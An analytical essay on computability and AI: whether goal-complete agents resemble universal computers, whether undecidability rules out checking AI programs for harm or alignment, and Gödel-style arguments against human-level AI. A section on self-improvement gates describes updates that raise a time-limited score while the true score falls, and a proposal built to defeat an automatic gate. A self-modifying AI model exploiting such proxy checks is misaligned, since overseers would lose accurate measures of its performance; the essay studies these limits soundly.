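Shapira agreed that an agent that steers the future slowly or weakly enough is a degenerate case of goal-completeness, but he thought Turing-completeness had the same problem. He wrote that, by Razied's standard, one could ask whether a simple Turing machine that lists every possible output is a universal machine.

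A general goal-achiever is not like a universal computer, for a reason unrelated to speed. A universal machine has to give the output of the particular program it receives. If that program adds 2 and 3, the output is 101 in binary. A machine that lists 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on writes 101 in twelfth place, but nothing distinguishes 101 from the eleven strings before it. Somebody would have to do the sum to pick it out. The random agent does not have this difficulty, because the lock opens when the agent enters the right code.

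The random agent is more like a universal machine that waits a billion steps before carrying out each step of its program. That machine is very slow but still universal, because the definition of universality sets no time limit. If the definition of goal-completeness sets none either, the random agent is goal-complete wherever it is sure to succeed eventually. If "effectively" means reasonably fast, goal-completeness is a matter of degree, and someone has to decide how fast is fast enough. Shapira took the second view and defended the term as a name for a recognisable cluster of agents that are reasonably able to achieve goals, which includes humans but not other animals or narrow AI.

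A commenter then objected that the comparison with the listing machine fails because a Turing machine "needs to halt" and because optimisation has no single correct output. A universal machine halts exactly when the program it is running does, so the listing machine, which never halts, behaves wrongly for every program that halts. The point about halting therefore rules out the listing machine. It does not show that a universal machine and a goal-pursuer are unlike, because an agent can stop when it reaches its goal, provided it can tell that it has.

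The halting theorem applies to Shapira's original definition, although he did not see why halting mattered. He wrote that his analogy might have nothing that corresponds to the halting problem, and that the details of an analogy always differ. But "any goal" includes the goal of answering any given halting question correctly, and no software can achieve all such goals. So no software is literally goal-complete, whereas a universal machine can run every program.

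In the same reply, Shapira gave a weaker standard that avoids this problem. He said many people are goal-complete because their plans can be expected to score much better than chance on a very broad range of goals. An agent can meet that standard even if it fails at every hard halting question.

### Which differences matter

Every analogy has differences in its details, but a difference is harmless only if the conclusion does not depend on it. We therefore need to know the conclusion before we can judge the differences, and a commenter complained that it was unclear. Shapira's essay does open with a conclusion, that AGI will inevitably converge to goal-completeness. But much of the discussion was about whether goal-completeness is a coherent idea, and someone could accept the idea and still doubt the prediction.

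The prediction is that developers will replace AI systems built for particular tasks with systems that accept any goal, as manufacturers replaced dedicated circuits with programmable chips. The table lists the main differences between the two cases.

| | Universal computer | Goal-complete AI | Does the difference weaken the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A program | A goal | Yes. A program includes a method and a goal does not. |
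| Activity | Simulates the program | Pursues the goal in an environment | Yes. The agent may not know its environment, and the environment may not wait. |
| Standard | Exactly the program's output | Some degree of success | Yes. A general system may do a task worse than a specialised one. |
| When it stops | When the program halts | When it detects that it has reached the goal | No. |

A program is like a list of directions, and a goal is like an address. A driver who can turn left and right can follow any directions, even in an unfamiliar city, but needs a map to find an address. A universal chip carries out a method that an engineer has worked out, while a goal-complete AI would have to find the method itself. The success of universal chips gives little reason to think that a machine can find a method for every goal.

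Simulating a program also differs from pursuing a goal because delay does not change a simulated program's output. Suppose an interpreter makes a driving program run a hundred times slower, so that it takes 5 seconds to react instead of 0.05. The program still gives the same output, but at 50 kilometres an hour the car travels about 69 metres before it starts to brake, instead of 0.7 metres.

The difference in standards weakens the prediction most. Manufacturers could replace a circuit with a chip because a correct program produces the same outputs as the circuit. They might lose some speed, but the product would still work. Nothing guarantees that a general agent will play chess as well as a chess program or plan routes as well as a route planner.

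Degrees of success also make it unclear which of two agents is more general. Suppose one agent achieves 95% of the household goals people give it and 5% of the legal ones, while another achieves half of each. Which is more general depends on how much weight each kind of goal gets, and the definition of goal-completeness includes no weights.

The success of universal chips did not depend on halting. The program in a microwave oven typically repeats the same loop for as long as the oven has power, and manufacturers are happy with it. The prediction therefore doesn't depend on whether goal-pursuit has an exact counterpart to halting, and Shapira was right to be unmoved on this point.

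### What universality proves

Part of the comparison is a theorem. A universal computer can run any agent that is a program, given enough memory and enough time between actions.

The theorem does not show which agent to run. The same computer can run the agent that tries codes at random, which takes 36.5 billion years, and the one that uses the lamps, which takes two seconds. If somebody wrote a goal-complete AI, this computer could run it too, but the computer's existence is no evidence that anybody can write one.

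We can design an agent that resembles a universal machine much more closely. It would take another agent's program as input and copy that agent's actions, doing exactly as well as the other agent in any environment that waited for it to act. But its input, like a universal machine's, would be a method, so somebody who has only a goal would still have to find an agent worth copying.

By the diagonal argument, every computable, deterministic agent also has an environment that defeats it. Shapira was talking about our world, so this does not refute him. But it means that generality among agents has a limit that universality among computers does not.

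Shapira thought his disagreement with his critics came down to whether Eliezer Yudkowsky's notion of "optimization power" is coherent. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, measures this power by the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. If each code counts as one outcome, finding the right code for the 20-bit lock scores 20 bits, because only one outcome in 2^20 is as good. But the random agent also scores 20 bits after about 12 days. To capture what "effectively" means, the measure must also include the time or the number of attempts.

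### Reliability and cost

The longest dispute in the comments was about why electronics converged on universal chips. A computer engineer argued that they became standard because their components, called logic gates, are cheap and reliable. A universal chip takes more steps than a dedicated circuit to do the same job, which is acceptable only if the extra steps hardly ever go wrong.

Suppose a dedicated circuit does a job in 100 steps, a general chip needs 1,000, and a single error ruins the result.

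| Chance that each step works | Dedicated circuit succeeds | General chip succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

With the less reliable parts, no manufacturer would choose the general chip. With the more reliable ones, the difference is small enough to ignore.

The engineer thought AI was still like the less reliable parts. A general system that reasons at length and remembers its earlier thoughts is hard to debug, because nobody can tell which of those thoughts caused a failure. Engineers would therefore turn a general model back into a narrow one before giving it control of anything important. They could train a smaller model to imitate it, restrict its inputs and stop it from learning further. They would also add simple safeguards, like the thermal fuse in a water heater the engineer had examined, which cuts the power if the chip leaves the heating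 element on.

Shapira replied that a general chip is made of the same components as a dedicated circuit and is about as reliable. It is often more reliable, he argued, because software is easier to get right than a complex circuit and can monitor and correct itself. He conceded that the analogy would fail if goal-complete AI needed an unreliable component, but he saw no reason to expect that. He also predicted that goal-complete AI would outperform narrower systems, even at jobs such as driving a bus.

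The engineer's objection matters for the prediction because it concerns what caused the convergence in electronics. If reliable parts caused it and AI has no equivalent, the history of chips gives no reason to expect the same convergence in AI. Shapira's reply shows that general chips can be reliable, without showing the same for general agents.

One of the engineer's examples supports Shapira, though. The engineer preferred simple microcontrollers to small computers that run Linux because the microcontrollers are cheaper and more reliable. But a microcontroller is also a universal chip, so even an engineer who wanted the simplest workable part chose a programmable one.

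Generality may also take extra resources. *orthogonality is expensive*, which discusses an argument by a writer called Beren, points out that a specialised agent need not learn about features of its environment that do not affect its reward. On this view, full generality takes too many resources to be the default, and the future could bring a few fully general systems, several fairly general ones or many specialists. Shapira accepted that specialisation persists in electronics, where people still build dedicated chips for mining Bitcoin, and he expected a goal-complete AI to design specialised hardware of its own.

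Whether AI is converging is an empirical question, and some evidence published in 2026 favours Shapira. Two general-purpose language models outscored all but one of the specialised termination provers in the comparison by Sultan and colleagues. But that comparison was imperfect, covered one narrow field and tested answers instead of actions. Translating the Busy Beaver proofs with Claude is closer to pursuing a goal, but Lean could check every step of the result, and most goals people care about have no such checker.

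## Worked case: can an algorithm check what an AI program will do?

Several papers use the halting problem to argue that no algorithm can always tell in advance what an AI program will do. Unlike the comparison between agents and universal computers, this argument starts from a reduction from the halting problem. The dispute is about which programs, inputs and definitions of harm it covers.

### A program that does harm if another program stops

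Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, consider an algorithm that would decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. They suppose that somebody has defined harm precisely and written a routine, `harm_humans`, that certainly does harm and takes a finite time. They then describe this program:

```
halt_harm(T, I):
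    run T on I
    harm_humans()
```

Running `T` is pure calculation, so it harms nobody. On the input (`T`, `I`), `halt_harm` reaches its second line and does harm exactly when `T` stops on `I`. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program will do harm would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

The proof is sound, but it has little to do with harm or intelligence. It uses the same reduction that shows no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever print a particular symbol, with `harm_humans` in place of the print instruction.

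### The assumption about superintelligent machines

By the theorem, no checker is right about every program, but a checker might still be right about one particular AI. To rule this out, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, receive any input a universal machine could, and have an operation like `harm_humans` in its language.

No algorithm can decide, for every input, whether the single fixed program `halt_harm` will do harm. The same would be true of an AI that ran every program it received and let those programs call `harm_humans`, because anyone could send it `halt_harm` with any `T` and `I`.

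But an AI can satisfy the assumption, as Alfonseca and colleagues word it, and still be easy to check. Suppose an AI runs any program it receives as pure calculation and then displays the result, which harms nobody. Its language includes `harm_humans`, but its code never calls that routine, and the programs it runs cannot access it. A checker that always outputs "harmless" is right about this AI on every input. For the reduction to work, whether the AI does harm must depend on whether an arbitrary program stops.

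The AI must also run those programs without a time limit, because with a limit a checker could simulate what the AI would do on any given input.

Alfonseca and colleagues also compare the task with the Busy Beaver problem. They think that checking a large AI program for harm must be harder than finding which small Turing machine writes the most symbols before halting. When they wrote, nobody knew whether about 40 of the five-state machines halt, though a 2024 proof has since settled them all. This part of their argument is an analogy based on size, which is a poor guide to difficulty. A million-line program with no loops and no call to `harm_humans` is easy to check. Yet nobody knows whether Antihydra, a machine with only six states, halts.

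### Checking particular programs

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge replied a month after the article appeared. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem but points out that engineers want to check particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers can also write a program so that it is easier to verify, and they have proved that an entire operating system meets its specification.

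CSER also rejects the added assumption. An AI could surpass people at every task they routinely face without running arbitrary programs, so its designers could leave that ability out. Even a system that can run any program need not choose programs arbitrarily. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people normally pick calculations that are likely to finish and be useful.

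Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argue that verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligent machine would use a Turing-complete programming language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. But the program that prints "I am not dangerous" can also be written in a Turing-complete language. A language's capabilities do not determine what a given program written in it does. Rich inputs can greatly increase the computation needed to check a program, but this is a different obstacle from undecidability.

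CSER goes too far in saying that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Nobody designed Antihydra to be difficult, and a short program that searches for a mathematical counterexample can be just as hard to predict. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI agents increasingly write and run code as part of their work, so leaving out the ability to run arbitrary code would also limit what they can do. CSER also warns that a program may be predictable in principle but too complicated to predict in practice, which it considers a serious source of risk.

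The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people make progress on other undecidable problems, such as verifying source code, by accepting approximate solutions. They say a harm checker could at best have an error rate that is as small as we like but never zero.

The theorem does not rule out a checker that never approves a harmful program, provided the checker may reject some harmless ones. For example, a checker could approve a program only if `harm_humans` appears nowhere in its text and the program never runs code from its input. If calling that routine is the only way to do harm, every program this checker approves is harmless. It also rejects many harmless programs, including a version of `halt_harm` that always runs the same `T`, which never halts.

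In practice, the hard part is defining harm. The proof assumes that `harm_humans` is the only source of harm and that everyone can recognise it. A real checker would need a definition that covers what happens after the program's output reaches people, and computability theory cannot provide one.

### Properties that Rice's theorem does not cover

Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to conclude that no algorithm can decide whether a machine is harmful or superintelligent. Fox (2024) replies in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem does not cover every property of a machine.

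Fox calls any set of machines a trait. Rice's theorem applies only to traits that depend entirely on the function a machine computes. It does not cover the trait of finishing within some time limit, because pointless loops can slow a machine down without changing the function it computes.

Fox conjectures that intelligence and morality are traits of this kind, which a machine's outputs alone do not determine. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would probably have thought it less intelligent, however good its answers were. A self-driving bus that has one second to avoid a cliff behaves badly if it takes an hour to choose correctly.

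The objection is limited. Fox agrees that Rice's theorem applies to harmlessness as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, because their definition depends only on outputs. The argument from `halt_harm` doesn't use Rice's theorem, so Fox's point does not affect it. A trait that Rice's theorem doesn't cover may also still be undecidable. Fox proves that no single algorithm can decide, for every number of states, whether a program has that many states and halts on every input. Fox leaves open whether intelligence and morality are decidable, partly because nobody has defined them precisely enough.

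### Building only programs that halt

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) suppose that a program called a judge can determine whether any given output is acceptable for a given input. A system is aligned if the judge would accept its output on every input. No algorithm can decide, for every AI program, whether it is aligned. They propose to avoid this problem by building only AI systems that always halt.

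Engineers can, however, start with components that always finish, such as the layers of a neural network, and combine them so that the whole system always finishes too. An agent that calls a network in a loop would need something like a counter to end the loop. Melo and colleagues claim that if a system is guaranteed to halt, its alignment and other properties become decidable.

We can test this claim with another short program. Let `T` be any program that takes no input.

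```
report(n):
    repeat n times:
        carry out the next step of T
        if T has stopped:
            return "yes"
    return "no"
```

The loop runs at most *n* times, so `report` always halts, and a termination prover could confirm this at once. But it outputs "yes" for some number exactly when `T` halts. If `T` halts after a million steps, `report` outputs "no" for every number below a million and "yes" from a million on. An algorithm that could determine, for every `T`, whether `report` ever outputs "yes" would solve the halting problem. So if the judge rejects "yes", alignment is undecidable even among programs that always halt.

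If we know that a program always halts, we can find out what it does on any one input by running it. But we cannot run it on infinitely many inputs, so no finite number of tests can confirm that `report` never answers "yes".

Melo and colleagues also describe a design in which the judge checks each output individually before the system uses it. The system replaces any output that the judge rejects with one that it accepts. If the network and the judge always halt, every final output is acceptable, without anyone having to predict what the network will do. The replacements may make the system less useful, and somebody still has to write the judge.

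Programs like `report` also show that adding a time limit to Fox's traits can take them outside Rice's theorem without making them decidable. If `report` takes a string of symbols instead of a number and runs `T` for one step per symbol, its running time grows only moderately with the length of its input. With a time limit that allows for this growth, the trait "finishes in time and never answers yes" is still undecidable.

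An algorithm can check what a program will do on every input within a fixed number of steps. In a thousand steps, for example, a Turing machine can read at most a thousand symbols of its input, and later symbols can't affect what it does in that time. The algorithm therefore only has to run the program for a thousand steps on each possible sequence of the first thousand symbols.

### What a finite set of inputs changes

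Melo and colleagues are right that alignment is decidable for systems with finitely many possible inputs. In their main example, the input is always *L* bits long, so an algorithm can run the system on all 2^*L* inputs and apply the judge to each output.

Checking every input takes twice as much computation with each extra bit. Melo and colleagues recognise that this is impractical, and suggest 2^80 as a more manageable scale for the number of steps or states. One computer handling a billion cases a second would still need about 38 million years to get through 2^80 of them.

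The undecidable question about `report` becomes decidable if its input is limited. If *n* can be at most *N*, `report` answers "yes" to some allowed number exactly when `T` stops within *N* steps. An algorithm can check this by running `T` for up to *N* steps, though there isn't always a much faster way.

Other programs have more structure. Melo and colleagues mention dividing a network's inputs into regions instead of testing them one by one. Many networks are made of units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. Once we fix which units receive negative numbers, the network does only additions and multiplications by constants, which are easy to analyse. But a network with 50 of these units can have up to 2^50, or about 10^15, combinations to analyse.

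This difficulty extends beyond any one method. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects results on how hard verification is. For networks of this kind, verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, which means roughly that an algorithm can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. For one simplified kind of transformer, the type of network behind language models, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems an algorithm can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

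All these problems are decidable. The results concern worst cases and, as Großmann says, do not imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify.

### The 2026 results on alignment

The papers by Großmann and by Moser and colleagues are preprints that have not been peer reviewed, as are two others from 2026 that claim new limits on what algorithms can certify.

Großmann argues that alignment is not solvable in general, citing a 2026 result by Agarwal. Agarwal shows that deciding whether a system has a given non-trivial alignment property on all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, which contain no loops, and undecidable for Turing-complete systems. NP-hard means at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. We would expect the undecidability from Rice's theorem, but the result about feed-forward networks goes further, because Rice's theorem does not apply to a class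 of programs that always halt. Agarwal also shows that finitely many observations cannot generally certify such a property when the inputs have no limit. `report` is a simple example.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues, agreeing that an algorithm can check one finite system by exhaustive search but arguing that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite systems.

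The argument uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about first-order logic, a formal language with words such as "and", "not", "for every" and "there is". Trakhtenbrot showed that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of this language, whether it is true in all finite structures, where a structure is a collection of objects with relations between them. The proof translates a Turing machine into a sentence that describes a finite table of times and tape cells recording a halting run of the machine. Such a table exists exactly when the machine halts.

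Gumbau Mezquita interprets the structures as possible hardware configurations. The result is an old theorem with a new interpretation, and it does not come from Rice's theorem. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that a certificate must cover structures of any size, because a self-modifying AI might turn itself into any of them. If the available hardware limits their size, however, there are only finitely many, and an algorithm can check them one at a time.

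Such a check could take an enormous amount of time, but the preprint goes too far in claiming that if some PSPACE problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, then some specifications have no checking procedure faster than exponential. This does not follow, because there are running times between polynomial and exponential.

A second theorem is about AI systems that modify themselves. Let an update rule be an algorithm that turns any program into its next version. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain update rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its safety status stays the same, meaning that the old and new versions are both safe or both unsafe. The proof assumes that

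- safety depends only on the function a program computes, and a program that never answers counts as unsafe,
- the function computed by the new version depends only on the function computed by the old one, and
- the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and leaves a program that never answers unsafe.

Under these assumptions, whether a program keeps the same safety status depends only on the function it computes, so Rice's theorem applies directly. Gumbau Mezquita describes this as applying the theorem one level up. The second assumption is a severe restriction, because a program that edits its own code usually works on the text, and the same edit can affect two programs differently even if they computed the same function before.

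Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will remain safe after the next update. This does not follow from the theorem. Suppose the update rule replaces every program with the same harmful program. All three assumptions hold, and deciding whether a program's status stays the same would require knowing whether it was originally safe, which is undecidable. But if we already know the program was safe, we know the next version will not be.

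The conclusion does hold for some other update rules. Suppose a harmless program only prints the text of a program `T`. The update turns it into a program that, on input *n*, runs `T` for *n* steps and does harm if `T` has stopped. The updated program is safe only if `T` never halts, which no algorithm can decide for every `T`. Whether a safety certificate can remain valid after an update therefore depends on what the update is allowed to do.

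### Certifying general intelligence

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) asks whether an algorithm could certify that an agent has general intelligence. The paper defines general intelligence relative to a set of tasks, the probability of each task, a measure of performance, and a budget for resources such as time and memory. Majumdar's theorem is that no algorithm can always decide correctly from an agent's description whether the agent meets this definition. The theorem assumes that some agents within the budget meet the definition and others do not.

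The proof simply applies Rice's theorem to the property of general intelligence. But it has a gap, because Rice's theorem is about all programs, including those that run forever, while Majumdar considers only agents that stay within the budget. The proof of Rice's theorem builds a program that first runs another program for as long as it takes, which could exceed any budget.

For example, suppose there are ten tasks that involve no chance, and each agent may take at most a million steps on each. An algorithm can run any agent on all ten tasks and check whether it performs well enough. Some agents pass and others fail, so the theorem's condition holds, but certification is decidable.

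This conclusion need not change much if there are infinitely many tasks. If an algorithm can calculate the tasks' probabilities, it can find a finite set of tasks with a combined probability of at least 99.9%. If it can also simulate each task within the budget, testing the agent on that set gives its overall success rate to within 0.1 percentage points. As with discounted rewards, the remaining difficulty is judging an agent whose score is exactly at the threshold.

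Majumdar concludes that plans for an AI to improve itself repeatedly are ill-posed if they rely on the AI certifying its own generality. The theorem would need a proof for agents with limited resources before it could support this conclusion.

### Certifying self-improvement

Moser and colleagues study systems that propose changes to their own programs. An automatic gate reads the current program *p* and a proposed replacement *q*, and must always finish with "accept" or "reject". A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when its input is 0, and scores 0 otherwise. The replacement is an improvement if it scores higher than the current program.

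Moser and colleagues' first theorem is that no gate can accept every improvement and nothing else. Let *p* be a program that outputs 0, and let *q* be a program that runs the gate on *p* and its own text. If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1 and is an improvement. The proof uses the same method as `contrary`, with a gate instead of a halting tester. Moser and colleagues say the theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, because "scores higher than *p*" is a property of the function *q* computes.

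The second theorem goes further by covering a search program that only has to find one improvement on a list of proposals, if the list contains any. The searcher can read the code that produces the list, must always finish, and may return only an improvement or "none found". Moser and colleagues prove that every such searcher fails on some list. The first proposal on that list runs the searcher, then outputs 0 if the searcher chose this proposal and 1 otherwise. The other proposals are copies of *p*. The searcher therefore either chooses a program that is no better than *p* or misses the only improvement.

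The argument depends on the requirement that the searcher always finish. If we already know that *p* outputs 0, a searcher that is allowed to run forever can run all the proposals in parallel, as in Levin's search, and will find an improvement if one exists. The trick proposal does not defeat this searcher, because the two would run each other forever and the proposal would never output 1.

Randomness does not help a gate that has to be right with probability at least 2/3 in every case. If such a gate existed, an ordinary program could simulate it on every possible sequence of coin tosses and give the more likely answer. That program would be a perfect gate, which the theorems rule out. The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a human, because they apply only to fully automatic procedures.

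Moser and colleagues also prove that the search can succeed under certain limits. Suppose the score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps, and the searcher has to consider only a fixed number of proposals, each produced within a time limit. The searcher can then test them all and return an improvement if there is one. The trick proposal no longer works, because it would have to run the whole search within the time allowed for one test. The preprint comes with a computer-checkable proof of these three theorems, written in Lean.

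A time limit causes a different problem, unrelated to undecidability. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates in which the score within the limit always rises while the true score falls. The table applies their construction to ten tasks. A slow answer is one that is correct but arrives after the limit.

| Version | Correct and fast | Correct but slow | Wrong | Score within the limit | True score |
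|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow answer fast and another wrong. A perfect gate for the limited score accepts all five updates, although the final version solves only half as many tasks as the original. No program in the series refers to itself or tries to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss if the limit were long enough for the slow answers.

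## Worked case: does the halting problem rule out human-level AI?

Some writers use the theorems of Turing, Gödel and Rice to argue that no program can ever match human intelligence. To succeed, they have to find something people can do that no program can. We can therefore test each argument by asking whether it would also show that people lack general intelligence.

### Truths that a machine cannot prove

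The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that minds are not machines. He relies on three premises:

1. A machine has a definite number of kinds of operation and starting assumptions. We could therefore write down its work as proofs in a formal system, and the arithmetical truths it can produce are the theorems of that system.
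2. If the system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, which amounts to "this sentence is unprovable in the system".
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.

So a person can do something that the machine cannot. If somebody adds the missing sentence to the machine, they get a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Lucas compares this to a game in which his opponent names a machine and he replies with something it cannot do. With his first premise, he answers in advance Franzén's complaint that loose uses of Gödel are about things that are not formal systems.

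Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, concedes that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies directly to machines, though he thought Gödel's gave him something more. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, the physicist Roger Penrose did use Turing's theorem in his version of 1989. We can put the idea in terms of halting. Suppose a machine *M* prints claims that particular programs never stop, and all its claims are true. Now consider this program:

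```
wait():
    run M and read its claims
    if M prints "wait never stops":
        stop
    otherwise keep waiting
```

If *M* printed that claim, `wait` would stop and the claim would be false. So *M* never prints it, and `wait` never stops. We have worked out a truth that *M* will never print.

Even if this argument succeeds, it shows only a small difference. Lucas grants that machines may outdo people in nearly every respect and that the question they fail on is rather trivial. One difference is enough for him because he wants to show that minds and machines differ. He does not infer that a system lacks general intelligence because it fails on some problem. An AI that could do everything people do except assert its own Gödel sentence would count as human-level by most standards. Lucas also allows that engineers might build something so complex that it answers its Gödel question correctly.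 He would then say that they had created a mind and that it was no longer a machine.

### Knowing that one is consistent

The standard reply is that Gödel's theorem has a condition. If the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. A machine can prove this conditional as well as a person can, but by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent machine cannot prove its own consistency. A person who claims to see that the sentence is true must therefore know that the machine is consistent. The halting version has the same condition. If *M* printed every possible claim, true or false, it would print the one about `wait`, and `wait` would stop.

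If the machine is meant to model the person's mind, the person has to know that their own reasoning is consistent. Lucas gives several reasons to think we can know this. People do contradict themselves, but they treat contradictions as mistakes and correct them. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, yet people do not believe everything. And we have to assume that we are consistent in order to think at all.

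None of these reasons settles the matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that having to assume something does not make it true, that a contradiction could be too well hidden for anyone to have used it, and that in some logics a contradiction does not imply every statement. Lucas himself mentions that the common-sense theory of sets turned out to be inconsistent. Drew McDermott, a critic of Penrose, gave the example of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood refuted it.

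Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that a person might be a machine too complicated for that person to understand, and so might never find the relevant Gödel sentence. He thought Lucas's argument shows at most that either no formal system captures all of human arithmetical ability, or one does but people cannot understand its specification. Gödel had concluded similarly in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable.

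Penrose tried to repair the argument in 1994. He supposed that a formal system *F* captures all his reasoning. He claimed to know that his reasoning is sound, so *F* is sound, and so is *F*′, which is *F* plus the assumption that he is *F*. He would therefore know that the Gödel sentence of *F*′ is true. But *F*′ cannot prove that sentence, and if he is *F*, his reasoning under that assumption is the same as that of *F*′. He concluded from this contradiction that no such *F* exists.

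David Chalmers thought the weak point was the claim that I know my own reasoning to be sound, and he tried to show that this claim leads to a contradiction by itself. If he is right, we should give up the claim instead of concluding that minds are not machines. Penrose replied that mathematicians' correctable mistakes do not matter, because only the conclusions they regard as "unassailable" have to be sound. McDermott found this reply too vague.

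People also seem to have the same kind of blind spot. In 1962 C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and everyone else can consistently assert it.

### What to say if people fail too

Someone who argues that AI cannot be generally intelligent because it fails on some problem can respond in three ways if people fail on a similar problem.

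**People are not algorithms.** This claim about how brains work needs its own evidence. Penrose accepted it and proposed that consciousness arises from quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells, and that we will not understand it without a much deeper physics. Stanley Klein objected that the brain is too warm and floppy for such effects to be likely. Even if people are not algorithms, the arguer still has to show that they can solve problems that algorithms cannot. A fair coin is not an algorithm either, but tossing one doesn't solve the halting problem. Nobody has shown that people could answer every halting question, and nobody has yet determined whether Antihydra halts.

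**People don't have to be right in every case to count as intelligent.** We call a doctor intelligent even though she sometimes makes a wrong diagnosis, so an AI that makes occasional mistakes may be intelligent too. To rule out human-level AI, the argument has to show that no program can meet the standard we use for people. The halting theorem doesn't show this, because it only proves that no program can correctly decide in every case whether a program halts.

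If the arguer's definition of general intelligence is too strong, neither people nor programs meet it. The theorem may be correct, but it leaves open whether a program could do everything that people do.

### Shorter arguments from Rice's theorem

People also post much shorter impossibility arguments online. Some define AGI as an algorithm that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people do. They then assume that every problem has a best answer, and measure how far the algorithm's answer falls short of it. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether a given program always comes close to the best answer, and they conclude from this that no program always does.

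Programs with a given property can exist even if no algorithm can identify them all. For example, many programs compute squares, but no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it computes squares. Rice's theorem applies to a property only if some program has it, so applying the theorem to "always comes close to the best answer" assumes that some program does.

Adding the condition that no program can list the set of problems does not help the argument. Suppose each problem is to count the symbols in the text of a program that runs forever. No program can list exactly the programs that run forever, but a simple algorithm still solves every one of these problems.

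Even a correct proof along these lines would not rule out human-level AI, because AGI was defined by comparison with people, while the supposed theorem compares an algorithm with the best possible answer. On a hard enough problem, people fall short of the best answer too. A defender may reply that people can make a decision, though perhaps a wrong one, when an algorithm would go on computing. But a program can also stop after a minute and guess, so this reply works only if wrong decisions are acceptable from people and not from programs.

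Another version of the argument is that an algorithm with a fixed set of symbols cannot form new concepts, so an AI that knew only Newton's physics could never arrive at Einstein's. But physicists did not need a new alphabet to write about relativity, because a finite alphabet allows infinitely many texts.

Contrary to another claim, learning does not have to fail when extreme events are so common that a quantity has no finite average. Suppose the chance of losing more than *x* pounds is 1/*x*, for every *x* from 1 upwards. The average loss is infinite, but half of all losses are below £2, and a program can learn this from a sample. Where the lack of a finite average does cause problems, people face them too.

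Another argument starts from the fact that a conscious, human-level intelligence can respond to any answer by asking "Why?" Its programmer would have to specify in advance when to be satisfied and when to ask again, which supposedly leads to the halting problem. But the argument contains no reduction of the halting problem to the problem of deciding when to stop asking. A rule such as "stop after ten questions" is easy to program. Finding the ideal place to stop in every possible conversation might be undecidable, but humans can't do that either, so a human-level AI wouldn't need to.

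### The demand for a perfect model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning. They hold that engineers can produce human-level intelligence only by emulating the human brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. They conclude that nobody can build this model because the brain is a complex system whose behaviour depends on more than its last few steps, and averaging that behaviour over time loses information.

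They set a high standard for AGI, writing that "inexact predictions are insufficient" if it is to replace people in complex tasks in natural environments.

They give the halting problem as an example of the kind of impossibility they mean. Rapaport objects that they offer no comparable proof. Most of their evidence is that no known method can model complex systems well enough. To show that no possible method could, they appeal to the opinions of leading physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. One textbook they cite even describes complex systems as algorithmic.

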